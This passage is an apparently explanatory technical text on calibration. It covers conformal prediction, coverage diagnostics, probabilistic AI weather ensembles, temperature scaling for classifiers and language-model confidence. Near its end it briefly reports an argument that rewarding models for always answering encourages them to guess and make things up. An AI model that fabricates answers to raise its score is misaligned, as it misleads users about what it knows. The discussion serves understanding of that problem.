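With 99 held-out thermometer readings, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 0.8 °C and the model predicts 20 °C, the interval runs from 19.2 to 20.8 °C.

The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest and therefore at most q (ties can only raise this probability). The guarantee holds even if the model is bad. A model that always predicted 0 °C for the bath at 20 °C would get intervals from about −20.6 to 20.6 °C, which are valid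 but too wide to be useful.

The 90% is also an average over possible held-out samples. With 99 held-out cases, the true coverage of the intervals typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 999 by about one. With fewer than nine cases, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, and the interval is infinitely wide. The guarantee no longer holds if the thermometer drifts after the investigator collects the held-out readings, because the new errors come from a different distribution.

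If the model already predicts a standard deviation, the score can be the error divided by it. For the forecast with standard deviation 1 and outcomes with standard deviation 2, q would be about 3.3, which would double the interval's width and raise its coverage from 59% to 90%. *Conformalized quantile regression* instead starts from predicted quantiles and moves both ends of the interval by the same amount. Dheur and Ben Taieb show that recalibrating quantiles can also be a special case of conformal prediction, and they attribute its good calibration to the same guarantee.

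### Coverage that differs between inputs

Average coverage can hide large differences in coverage between groups of inputs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half, and the model predicts every mean correctly. Conformal prediction with absolute errors gives every case an interval of about ±3.85. This covers nearly 100% of outcomes for the low-noise inputs and 80% for the high-noise ones, an average of 90%.

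*Conditional coverage* would mean that the interval contains the outcome 90% of the time for every input separately. No method can guarantee this from a finite data set without assumptions about the distribution, unless its intervals are uselessly long. Suppose that outcomes are a million times larger than elsewhere in a region of inputs too small to appear in the data. The data look the same with or without such a region, so a method must give the same interval there in both cases. To guarantee 90% coverage in both, its intervals would have to include any given extreme value at least 90% of the time, for any input, which would make them infinitely long on average.

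Using a separate q for each group can guarantee coverage for a few large groups. In the example, the quiet inputs would get ±1.64 and the noisy ones ±4.93. *pintervals* (2026) applied this to data on US counties and found more even coverage across Census regions than with a single q. The drawback is that each group needs its own held-out cases.

Investigators can also check how much coverage varies between inputs. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with two common methods. One averages the gap between actual and intended coverage over groups of similar inputs. With 50 cases per group, the average gap would be about three percentage points by chance, even if every input had exactly 90% coverage. The other, *worst-slab coverage*, looks for the slice of the input space with the lowest coverage, among many slices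 that each contain at least a minimum share of the cases. The lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, so this method exaggerates the problem in small samples. Finding the slice in one part of the data and measuring its coverage in another avoids this.

Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict from the input whether the outcome will fall inside the interval. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can have a better expected Brier score than a constant prediction of 0.9. If coverage varies with the input as p(x), a classifier that predicts p(x) exactly improves the expected score by the average of (p(x) − 0.9)², which is 0.01 in the example with quiet and noisy inputs. As with V-ECE, the expected improvement on cases not used to train the classifier is a lower bound on this average.

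Zhou and colleagues also train a classifier, but they average the distance between its predictions and 0.9. A noisy classifier's predictions differ from 0.9 even when the true coverage is 0.9 for every input, so this average can make coverage look uneven when it isn't. The method's advantage is that it estimates coverage for each input. On hourly bicycle rentals, conformal prediction with absolute errors had close to 90% coverage overall but clearly less at commuting times. Dividing the errors by a predicted spread reduced this gap, and conformalized quantile regression gave the most even coverage. Zhou and colleagues suggest using at least about 800 cases for such a check.

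*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested current *tabular foundation models*, networks pretrained to predict one column of a table from the others, on 81 regression data sets. The seven models that output distributions usually had narrow intervals and nearly 90% coverage without correction. Worst-slab coverage was lower than average coverage for every model, although the difference was small for the best ones. Conformal prediction improved these models little, since their average coverage was already good, and it did not reliably even out coverage between groups. A model's accuracy on a data set was also a poor guide to its calibration on that data set.

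Groups need to be chosen with care, because intervals can contain about the right share of true values overall but far too few in one group. In *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels*, Franzoni, Bülte and colleagues (2026) predicted five properties of clouds from simulated satellite images. Intervals of one standard deviation either side of the mean contained 69% to 76% of the true values, depending on the property, close to the 68% expected. But for one property, the share of sky covered by clouds, the intervals contained only 44% of the true values when the clouds were thick, broken and made of both water and ice. These clouds made up 5% of about 3.1 million test cases, far too many for chance to explain the gap.

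However, the researchers defined this group by the true cloud properties, including the cloud cover itself. Even perfect forecasts can have poor coverage in a group selected by outcome. When the researchers grouped cases by predicted thickness and cloud cover instead, coverage was mostly slightly too high in groups with enough cases. The 44% is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow for any group a user could identify in advance.

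### Outputs with several dimensions

When a model predicts several numbers at once, checking each one separately does not show whether the model predicts their dependence correctly. Suppose the temperatures in two neighbouring towns each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. A forecast that has the right bell curve for each town but no correlation between them has uniform PIT values for both towns, but it gives a 25% probability that both are warmer than average, when the true probability is 43%.

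The *energy score* extends the CRPS to several dimensions by replacing absolute differences with distances between points:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the observed point. It is strictly proper (for distributions with a finite average distance from the origin). In the example, though, the expected scores differ little: 0.83 for the true distribution and 0.86 for the forecast without correlation. The log score separates them more clearly, at 2.01 and 2.84 nats.

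Like the CRPS, the energy score penalizes poor predictions less severely than the log score does. Franzoni and colleagues found that training with the log score was unstable because some predicted variances were very small. The resulting network had a worse energy score than one trained on the energy score (6.1 versus 4.0), and larger errors in the predicted means of all five properties. The energy score depends on the variables' units, so without rescaling, a variable with large numerical values can dominate it.

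An investigator can also compute the PIT for a combination of outputs that matters to users, such as the difference between the two towns' temperatures. That difference has a true standard deviation of 0.45, but the forecast without correlation implies 1.41, so the PIT histogram would have a tall hump in the middle.

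## Single forecasts and ensembles in AI weather prediction

Weather services issue forecasts several times a day, and stations, radar and satellites then record what happened, so a predictive distribution for the weather can soon be checked against thousands of new outcomes. Forecasters usually represent that distribution with an ensemble, a set of forecasts called *members* that each describe one way the weather could develop. If 15 of 50 members predict rain in Paris on Friday, the predicted probability is 30%.

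Researchers compare most AI models with ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Each forecast in the ensemble solves the equations of the atmosphere from slightly different starting conditions, with random changes to the model.

### Why a single forecast loses storms

Most of the first AI weather models produced a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error. This loss makes a network predict the conditional mean, so the forecast averages over all the places where a storm might be.

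Suppose a storm will bring 30 mm of rain to exactly one of ten towns, each equally likely. These are the expected squared errors, added up over the towns:

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 30 mm in one town, none elsewhere | 1,620 |
| No rain anywhere | 900 |
| 3 mm in every town | 810 |

The best forecast under this loss is drizzle everywhere, which cannot happen and would never trigger a warning set at 20 mm. A forecast of a realistic storm scores worst because it usually gets what meteorologists call a double penalty, once for the town where the storm was forecast and once for the town it hit. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) attributes the smoothing in AI forecasts to this penalty. The smoothing grows with lead time because the storm's possible positions spread out.

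*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) shows how training on squared error can blur a forecast, using the example of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GraphCast, which was trained this way, produced a humidity map that was blurry one day ahead and blurrier fifteen days ahead. The map resembled the average of an ensemble whose members were all sharp.

Quantities computed from an average can also be misleading. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the west or the east, the average wind vector is zero, so the speed computed from it is zero even though the actual speed will be 10 m/s. GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average for this reason.

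Running such a model from many starting conditions to make an ensemble doesn't solve the problem. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, adding extra random perturbations to widen the spread. The ensemble was still overconfident, and it had a better CRPS than ENS for only 27% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time.

Single forecasts remain useful, and Lang and colleagues note that such forecasts have predicted many extreme events. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), ECMWF put AIFS Single, a model trained on squared error, into operation in February 2025.

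### Sampling the next state with a diffusion model

GenCast, developed at Google DeepMind, describes the atmosphere with about 87 million numbers, such as temperature and wind at each point of a global grid. It uses the two most recent states of the atmosphere to predict a probability distribution for the state 12 hours later.

GenCast draws a sample by starting from random noise and refining it in 20 steps, which take 39 passes through the network. The result is the change from the present state to the next. GenCast adds this change to the present state, feeds the new state back in, and does this 30 times in total to reach day 15. Different noise gives a different ensemble member, and each map stays sharp because it shows the storm in one position.

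Price and colleagues trained GenCast on reconstructions of the weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. Generating one 15-day forecast in an ensemble took about eight minutes on a single specialised chip.

### Training on the CRPS of a few forecasts

A faster method feeds random numbers into the network and trains it so that the resulting forecasts have a good CRPS. Each time step then needs only one pass. Let x₁ to x_M be the values that M members predict for one place and time, and let y be the outcome. The direct estimate of the CRPS is

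CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The double sum includes M terms that compare a member with itself. These terms are always zero, so the formula underestimates the typical distance between two independent members. The *fair CRPS* corrects this by replacing 2M² with 2M(M − 1).

The correction matters most for small ensembles. Suppose the outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the network also predicts a bell curve and only has to learn its width. Training on the uncorrected formula would give a standard deviation of 0.38 with two members and 0.96 with fifty, while the fair version would give 1 with any number of members.

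With two members, the fair CRPS is the distance from the outcome to the interval between them. If the members predict 19 and 22 °C, an outcome of 20 °C scores 0 and an outcome of 24 °C scores 2. The network can't achieve a low score by always putting one member far too low and the other far too high, because it draws both independently from the same distribution. If that distribution produced far too low and far too high values equally often, both members would land on the same side, far from the outcome, in half of the cases.

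If one of the two members equals the outcome exactly, the other can take any value without changing the fair score. Lang and colleagues point out that the low-precision arithmetic used in training makes such matches more likely. Their *almost fair CRPS* therefore combines 95% of the fair score with 5% of the uncorrected one.

Lang and colleagues developed this method at ECMWF, using two or four members per training example and adding separate noise at each point of the network's internal grid. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, used two members and only 32 random numbers for the whole globe. These numbers adjust layers throughout the network, so each draw in effect gives a slightly different network. They trained four such networks to represent uncertainty about the model itself, and took an equal number of members from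 each. Their system, which Google calls WeatherNext 2, produced each 15-day ensemble member eight times faster than GenCast, with a time step half as long.

### Systems in use in late 2026

| System | Training | Surface grid | Time step | Members | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Diffusion | 0.25° | 12 hours | 50 in tests | Deprecated in July 2026 |
| WeatherNext 2 | CRPS | 0.25° | 6 hours | 64 | Still available |
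| WeatherNext 3 | CRPS | 0.1° | 1 hour | 64 | In operation |
| AIFS ENS v2 | CRPS at two or more scales | 0.25° | 6 hours | 51 | In operation |

In *Model deprecation*, Google tells users of GenCast's operational data to move to WeatherNext 3. The new model, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), starts a forecast every hour using recent satellite images. It is also trained directly on weather station data and satellite-based estimates of rain. Google uses its forecasts in Search and Maps.

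ECMWF introduced the second version of its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, on 12 May 2026 and continues to run the physics-based ensemble alongside it. The AI ensemble still needs starting conditions from the physics-based system. ECMWF reported that the first version was over ten times faster than the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy.

### Scores against the physics-based ensemble

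In the 2019 test, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ENS for 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. WeatherNext 2 improved on GenCast's CRPS by 6.5% on average in 2023. From February to September 2024, the model by Lang and colleagues improved on ENS by 5% to 20% for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. It was often worse than ENS above about 16 km, and its rain forecasts were worse after about eight days, probably because the ensemble members had become too similar.

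WeatherNext 3 was about 5% better than WeatherNext 2 at most altitudes in 2024. At weather stations it had not trained on, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than ENS's at short range. Rasp and colleagues also compared the live forecasts of WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS v2 from 1 July to 11 August 2026, and found that WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better at altitude in the first week. AIFS ENS v2 did well against ENS on rain measured by gauges.

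Six weeks is a short test, and the developers of each model produced these numbers. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) also cites live evaluations by Brightband, an independent company, which rank the model first.

The data used to score forecasts can matter as much as who does the scoring. Most of these scores compare forecasts with an *analysis*, a complete map of the atmosphere that a physics-based model produces by combining observations with an earlier forecast. Price and colleagues note that scoring against one analysis favours ensembles that are too narrow at short range. When the forecast starts, an ensemble whose members all matched the analysis would get the best CRPS, even though the analysis is uncertain. Scoring against weather station observations avoids this problem but leaves large parts of the world unchecked.

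How much rain forecasts appear to improve depends heavily on the data used to check them. WeatherNext 3 reduced the CRPS by up to 60% against a satellite product, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. Because the satellite product was one of the model's training targets, the smaller gains against radar and gauges are better evidence of improvement.

### Rank histograms and spread

A *rank histogram* is the ensemble version of the PIT histogram. For each forecast, counting how many of the ensemble's M members are below the outcome gives the outcome one of M + 1 ranks. If the outcome behaves like one more member, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. With 50 members, the outcome should then fall outside the ensemble's range in 2 of 51 cases, or about 4%. If the ensemble were only half as wide as it should be, this would happen about 27% of the time, and the histogram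 would be U-shaped.

GenCast's histograms were mostly flat, while those of the perturbed GraphCast were U-shaped.

Meteorologists also compare the *spread*, the typical standard deviation of the members, with the typical error of their mean. Suppose the members and the outcome are independent draws from a distribution with variance s². The outcome differs from the true mean with variance s², and the ensemble mean differs from it with variance s²/M. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore

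s² + s²/M = s²(M + 1)/M.

With 50 members, this is only 2% more than the variance of the members, so the spread should nearly equal the error. The *spread-skill ratio* includes the correction for size:

√((M + 1)/M) × spread / error.

A ratio below 1 usually means overconfidence. The five runs of the Pacific Northwest pressure model, which agreed too closely, have a ratio of about 0.7.

A ratio of 1 is necessary for a good ensemble but not sufficient. The ratio compares averages, so too much spread in one region can offset too little in another. A constant bias also adds to the error, which can make a correctly spread ensemble look too narrow. Like other calibration checks, the ratio does not detect a forecast that ignores its input, such as an ensemble of past years' weather for the same date.

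WeatherNext 2 had ratios of spread to error very close to 1 for the variables shown at all forecast times. The spread of ECMWF's AI model was too large outside the tropics for several variables, and it matched the error less well than the spread of ENS did. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the starting conditions, which they took from ENS. These include extra perturbations that widen the physics-based ensemble to match its errors, which are larger than the AI model's. The AI model's spread improved in early tests with different perturbations.

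WeatherNext 3 has the opposite problem for tropical cyclones, where its range of wind strengths and storm sizes is too narrow. Rasp and colleagues suspect overfitting. A large network makes smaller errors on its training years than on new ones, so the spread it learns is too small for new years, much as learned variances shrink when a network fits noise.

The model already included a countermeasure against ensembles that are too narrow. During training, the network randomly switches off some of its units, the same ones for every member, so this can't contribute to the spread that the CRPS rewards. When forecasting, it switches off different units for each member, which widens the ensemble, though evidently not enough for cyclones.

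### Rain, rare extremes and changing conditions

Rasp and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in six hours. WeatherNext 3 was better calibrated than WeatherNext 2 and ENS, which were both overconfident, and it stayed well calibrated through day 15. The forecasts were again checked against the satellite product, so part of the other models' error may come from differences between that product and the rain they were trained on or simulated.

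Rasp and colleagues evaluated rain forecasts only up to 4 mm in six hours because correct forecasts of heavier rain were too rare to score reliably, and they left extreme rain for future work. Their calibration results therefore don't show whether flood-producing storms happen 10% of the time when the forecast gives them a 10% chance.

There is more evidence on heat and wind. Price and colleagues tested forecasts of temperatures above the 99.99th percentile, which they describe as a seven-year high. For people whose precautions cost a twentieth of the possible loss, GenCast's one-day forecasts were 1.9 times as valuable as ENS's, by the measure Palmer and Richardson used for rain.

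This measure doesn't test calibration, because for each ratio of cost to loss it uses whichever probability threshold would have worked best in the test year. A forecast that gave a probability of 20% whenever it should have given 5% might not be penalized. Brier scores do penalize such errors, and GenCast's were significantly better than those of ENS for the same extremes of heat, cold and wind. But a better score than ENS doesn't show that GenCast's probabilities were right.

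Ensemble size also limits the probabilities a forecast can give. An event with a true probability of 1% will be missing from a perfect 50-member ensemble about 60% of the time, and the ensemble's smallest nonzero probability is 2%. Someone who should act at a 1% probability needs a larger ensemble, which AI models can produce with little compute.

A year of global forecasts contains billions of predicted values but far fewer independent extremes, because one heatwave covers many grid points for days. The tests also cover only recent years. The significance tests for GenCast assume a stationary climate, so they can't show how reliable its probabilities would be decades from now.

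ECMWF found that a smaller change, an upgrade to the physics-based model that produces the starting data, made the first version of AIFS ENS perform worse. It therefore trained the second version partly on data from the upgraded model and introduced both on the same day. Monitoring outcomes every day can reveal such a problem quickly, but the model can be retrained only once data from the new conditions exist.

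### When training scores each place alone

The CRPS in these models usually scores each variable, place and time separately, so it doesn't directly reward consistency between them. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) shows this with sine waves. The true wave has a fixed length but a random starting position. At any single point, waves of every length then produce the same distribution of values, so an ensemble of waves that are far too short gets the same expected CRPS as one with the right length.

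The proposed multi-scale loss scores a smoothed version of each map and separately scores the detail that the smoothing removed. With three scales, waves of the right length scored best. In ECMWF's weather model, using two scales left the forecast scores practically unchanged but reduced unrealistic small-scale variation. ECMWF adopted the loss for AIFS ENS v2.

Google still trains on each place separately, but Alet and colleagues answer the criticism of this well. All the variation in the model's 87 million outputs comes from 32 random numbers that affect the whole globe, so the network cannot vary each place independently. They suspect that learning how places vary together is therefore the easiest way to get every place right. They tested this by scoring forecasts of regional averages and maximums, for regions from 120 to 3,828 km across. WeatherNext 2 outperformed GenCast by a mean of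 8.7% on the regional averages and 7.5% on the maximums, even though GenCast trains on whole maps.

The reply is convincing for regional totals but does not address flaws in individual forecasts. Maps from WeatherNext 2 sometimes have a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal grid, and the pattern is most severe in WeatherNext 3's rain and station forecasts. In the station forecasts, an ensemble member also tends to be too warm or too cold across the whole globe, and this error changes abruptly every six hours.

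These faults barely affect the probabilities for one town at one time. But using individual ensemble members to add up heating demand across a continent would probably give too wide a range of totals, because errors that should partly cancel between regions would all be in the same direction.

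## Calibration of image classifiers and language models

Image classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a strictly proper loss. They can still be badly calibrated, because a large network can fit its finite set of training images almost perfectly.

### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from the 1990s, with a newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's top-label probabilities roughly matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its top-label probabilities were far too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%.

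Overfitting can produce this pattern. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by making its raw scores more extreme. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the loss is 0.13 nats if the first class is correct, and doubling the scores reduces it to 0.02. But on a new image where the second class is correct, doubling the scores raises the loss from 2.1 to 4.0. Guo and colleagues saw signs of this while training a ResNet. Its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its negative log-likelihood (NLL) on those images got worse.

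Deeper and wider networks had higher calibration errors. Calibration errors were also higher in networks trained with batch normalization, which standardizes the activity inside a network, or with a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these features causes overconfidence.

*Temperature scaling* divides every raw score zₖ by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

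pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

For example, an image might have these scores:

| Class | Raw score | Probability with T = 1 | Probability with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Ship | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds between any two classes, so the odds of cat against dog fall from 7.4 to 2.7. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot change the classifier's accuracy.

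The investigator finds T by minimizing the NLL on held-out images. At the minimum, the average raw score of the correct class equals the average score expected under the predicted probabilities. Suppose that each of 1,000 held-out images has class scores of 4, 2 and 0, and that the correct class is the one with a score of 4 for 665 images, 2 for 245 and 0 for 90. The correct class then has an average score of 3.15. The probabilities at T = 1 are overconfident, because the average score expected under them is 3.70. At T = 2 the expected average is 3.15, so T = 2 minimizes the NLL.

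Guo and colleagues compared this method with more flexible ones, including *matrix scaling*, which replaces each score with a weighted sum of all the scores plus a constant. These are some of the ECEs, in percent:

| Data and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 13.24 |
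| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | did not converge |
| 20 News (articles), averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 9.10 |
| Reuters (articles), averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.58 |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and only 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images were available to fit them. Fitting a single parameter removed most of the calibration error on images, so most of the miscalibration must have been overconfidence of a similar degree across all cases.

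A single temperature can't correct a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about ships. Temperature scaling can also change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes, and another has 0.65 for one class and 0.035 for each of ten others. With a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.30, so the first image now has the higher confidence.

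### Recalibration in nearly 2,000 experiments

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of recalibration methods on predictions for images and tabular data, and ranked them by how much each improved the Brier score on new cases. Relabelling a model's outputs can't improve resolution, so any improvement must come from better calibration.

Recalibration helped image classifiers. On image tasks with several classes, the original probabilities beat fewer than 20% of the competing methods, while the best method, *structured matrix scaling*, beat nearly 95%. It has as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling but penalizes large corrections in a way that depends on the number of cases and classes. Ordinary matrix scaling was barely better than temperature scaling.

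The gains were smaller for older models that predict yes-or-no outcomes from tables. For these models, the original probabilities beat about half of the methods, and even the best method beat only about 60% of the alternatives.

Berta and colleagues found that methods that replace probabilities with bin averages did well on ECE measured with 15 bins, but often made the Brier score worse. Choosing a method by its ECE could therefore lead to less useful probabilities.

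### Newer networks and shifted data

The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found does not affect all modern networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer families, which do not use convolutions (the sliding filters in a ResNet), were highly accurate and were among the best calibrated both before and after temperature scaling.

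Minderer and colleagues could not attribute the difference to the amount of training data. They compared versions of one ResNet first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECEs were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They could not attribute the difference to model size either, because larger networks within most families were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images. They suspect that the architecture matters, but they did not isolate which part.

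All of this applies to new images of the same kind as the training images. Suppose a recalibrated classifier has an average top probability of 80% and an accuracy of 80% on sharp photographs. On blurred photographs, the average top probability might fall to 70% and the accuracy to 50%. A higher temperature would correct the overconfidence on blurred photographs but make the classifier underconfident on sharp ones. Finding that temperature would also require labelled blurred photographs.

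Minderer and colleagues tested image classifiers on images altered by blur, pixelation and other distortions at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the distortion increased, but calibration declined more slowly for the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on the distorted images, though they were worse calibrated on ordinary images.

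Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that methods that improve calibration on ordinary data don't necessarily improve it on shifted data. Minderer and colleagues later found that the architectures with the best calibration on ordinary images were also the best calibrated on several shifted sets. These results are compatible because the first study compared correction methods and the second compared architectures. According to the 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, recalibration alone does not make a model robust to shifted data. A user who expects the data to change therefore has reason to choose a better-calibrated architecture and to keep checking its predictions against outcomes.

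### Training losses meant to improve calibration

Researchers can also change the training loss instead of correcting the probabilities afterwards. *Label smoothing* replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a value such as 0.95 and divides the rest among the other classes. The *focal loss* multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class, so that confident correct predictions count for less.

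Neither loss is proper. For a two-class problem with a true probability of 0.9, the prediction that minimizes the expected loss is 0.86 under label smoothing with targets of 0.95 and 0.05, and about 0.69 under the focal loss with γ = 2. These losses can still improve calibration because they favour less confident predictions, which offsets overconfidence from overfitting. Whether the two effects cancel depends on the data.

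Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, compared cross-entropy with six such methods and a new one of their own. Their method keeps cross-entropy and adds a penalty when the network gives different predictions to inputs with similar internal features. The table gives NLLs on new cases for four of the methods, before and after temperature scaling:

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Neighbourhood penalty |
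|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.182 → 0.181 | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.184 → 0.170 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.776 → 0.761 |
| Covertype (a table) | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.365 → 0.293 | 0.277 → 0.259 | 0.250 → 0.245 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.785 → 0.707 | 0.641 → 0.636 | 0.802 → 0.729 |

Temperature scaling removed much of the apparent advantage in calibration, narrowing the spread in ECE between methods on the two CIFAR sets from 2.2–6.3 percentage points to 0.5–1.1. Differences in NLL were more persistent. Focal loss was much worse than cross-entropy on Covertype even after rescaling, while label smoothing was clearly better on 20 Newsgroups.

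Horowitz and Gal explain why their penalty and temperature scaling can complement each other. Making predictions for similar inputs agree can average out errors that differ between those inputs, but it can't remove overconfidence they share, which temperature scaling corrects. After temperature scaling, their method had the lowest NLL in seven of eight image and tabular settings, though not on text.

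In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) report that auxiliary losses are surprisingly ineffective, but the evidence is narrow. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with all four auxiliary losses and with each one removed in turn, training each version three times. Removing any one loss lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.0244 to between 0.0225 and 0.0238. These losses aim to sharpen class boundaries or improve features, so the experiment does not test losses designed for calibration. The comparison of VOLTA with ten other methods is even weaker evidence, because only VOLTA used features from a network pretrained on 1.28 million other images.

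Temperature scaling seems the sensible first step for a classifier, since it takes little compute and leaves accuracy unchanged. A new training loss is worth using if it still improves a proper score after temperature scaling.

### Three probabilities for one answer

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so it is in effect a classifier with a very large number of classes. But people usually want to know whether a whole answer is true. They can get a probability for an answer in several ways, which refer to different events:

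| Source | How to obtain it | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | The text continues with exactly these words |
| Agreement among samples | Ask many times and count matching answers | The model gives this answer again |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number, or whether its answer is true | The answer is correct |

A language model first learns to predict documents. Suppose that 30% of the documents containing "The capital of Australia is" continued with "Sydney". A perfectly calibrated model would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, even though the capital is Canberra. This probability matches how often people write "Sydney" there, but it is too high as a probability that Sydney is the capital.

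Token probabilities also depend on the wording. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.35), "It's Paris" (0.25), "The capital is Paris" (0.20) or "Lyon" (0.20). The three wordings that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.80, but the most probable of them has only 0.35. The entropy is 1.36 nats over wordings and 0.50 nats over meanings. The problem is worse for longer answers, because a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12 as a whole, even if every other likely sentence means the same thing.

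Counting sampled answers has the same problem unless the investigator groups them by meaning, which takes some judgement. "July 1969" and "1969" are the same answer to a question about the year of the first Moon landing, but not to a question about the month. Many experiments avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter.

A language model's stated confidence refers to the right event, which is whether its answer is correct, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its output. Learning to predict documents does not make answers labelled "90% sure" correct 90% of the time. The model would need training or examples that connect the numbers it states with how often its own answers have been correct.

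### What further training changes

Developers train a language model further so that it answers questions instead of continuing documents. They often reward it for correct answers, which changes what its token probabilities mean.

Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being correct and B a 40% chance. Under cross-entropy the best probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Now give the model one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability π, its expected reward is

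0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π,

which is highest at π = 1. The fully trained model always answers A. Its token probability for A is 1 and all its samples agree, but it is right only 60% of the time. The absolute error spoils probabilities in the same way. The model has not necessarily lost any knowledge, and choosing A every time is the best policy under this reward, but its token probabilities now describe its own behaviour.

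OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after further training. On multiple-choice exam questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that rewarding models for always giving an answer encourages them to make things up. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an equally knowledgeable model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

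A penalty for wrong answers teaches a model when to abstain, but doesn't teach it to report a probability. For that, the reward can include a proper score. Let the model give an answer and a confidence c, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the reward is y − (c − y)². If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

q − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (c − q)².

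The best confidence is c = q. The reward is then q², so the model still maximizes it by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

If the log score, which is also a proper score, replaces the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0. Training would therefore teach the model to give wrong answers, although its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

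Some of the damage that further training does to calibration is an error of scale, as it was for image classifiers, and refitting the temperature can correct it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied a language model that trains on its own outputs in repeated rounds. With the focal loss, replacing an outdated temperature with a refitted one lowered the ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, and the refitting needed no labelled answers. Ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.090.

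The focal loss did separate correct answers from wrong ones better, with an *AUROC* of 0.750 after rescaling, compared with 0.699 for ordinary training. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A model's AUROC can improve while its calibration gets worse, or the reverse, so a study that reports only one can miss a change in the other.

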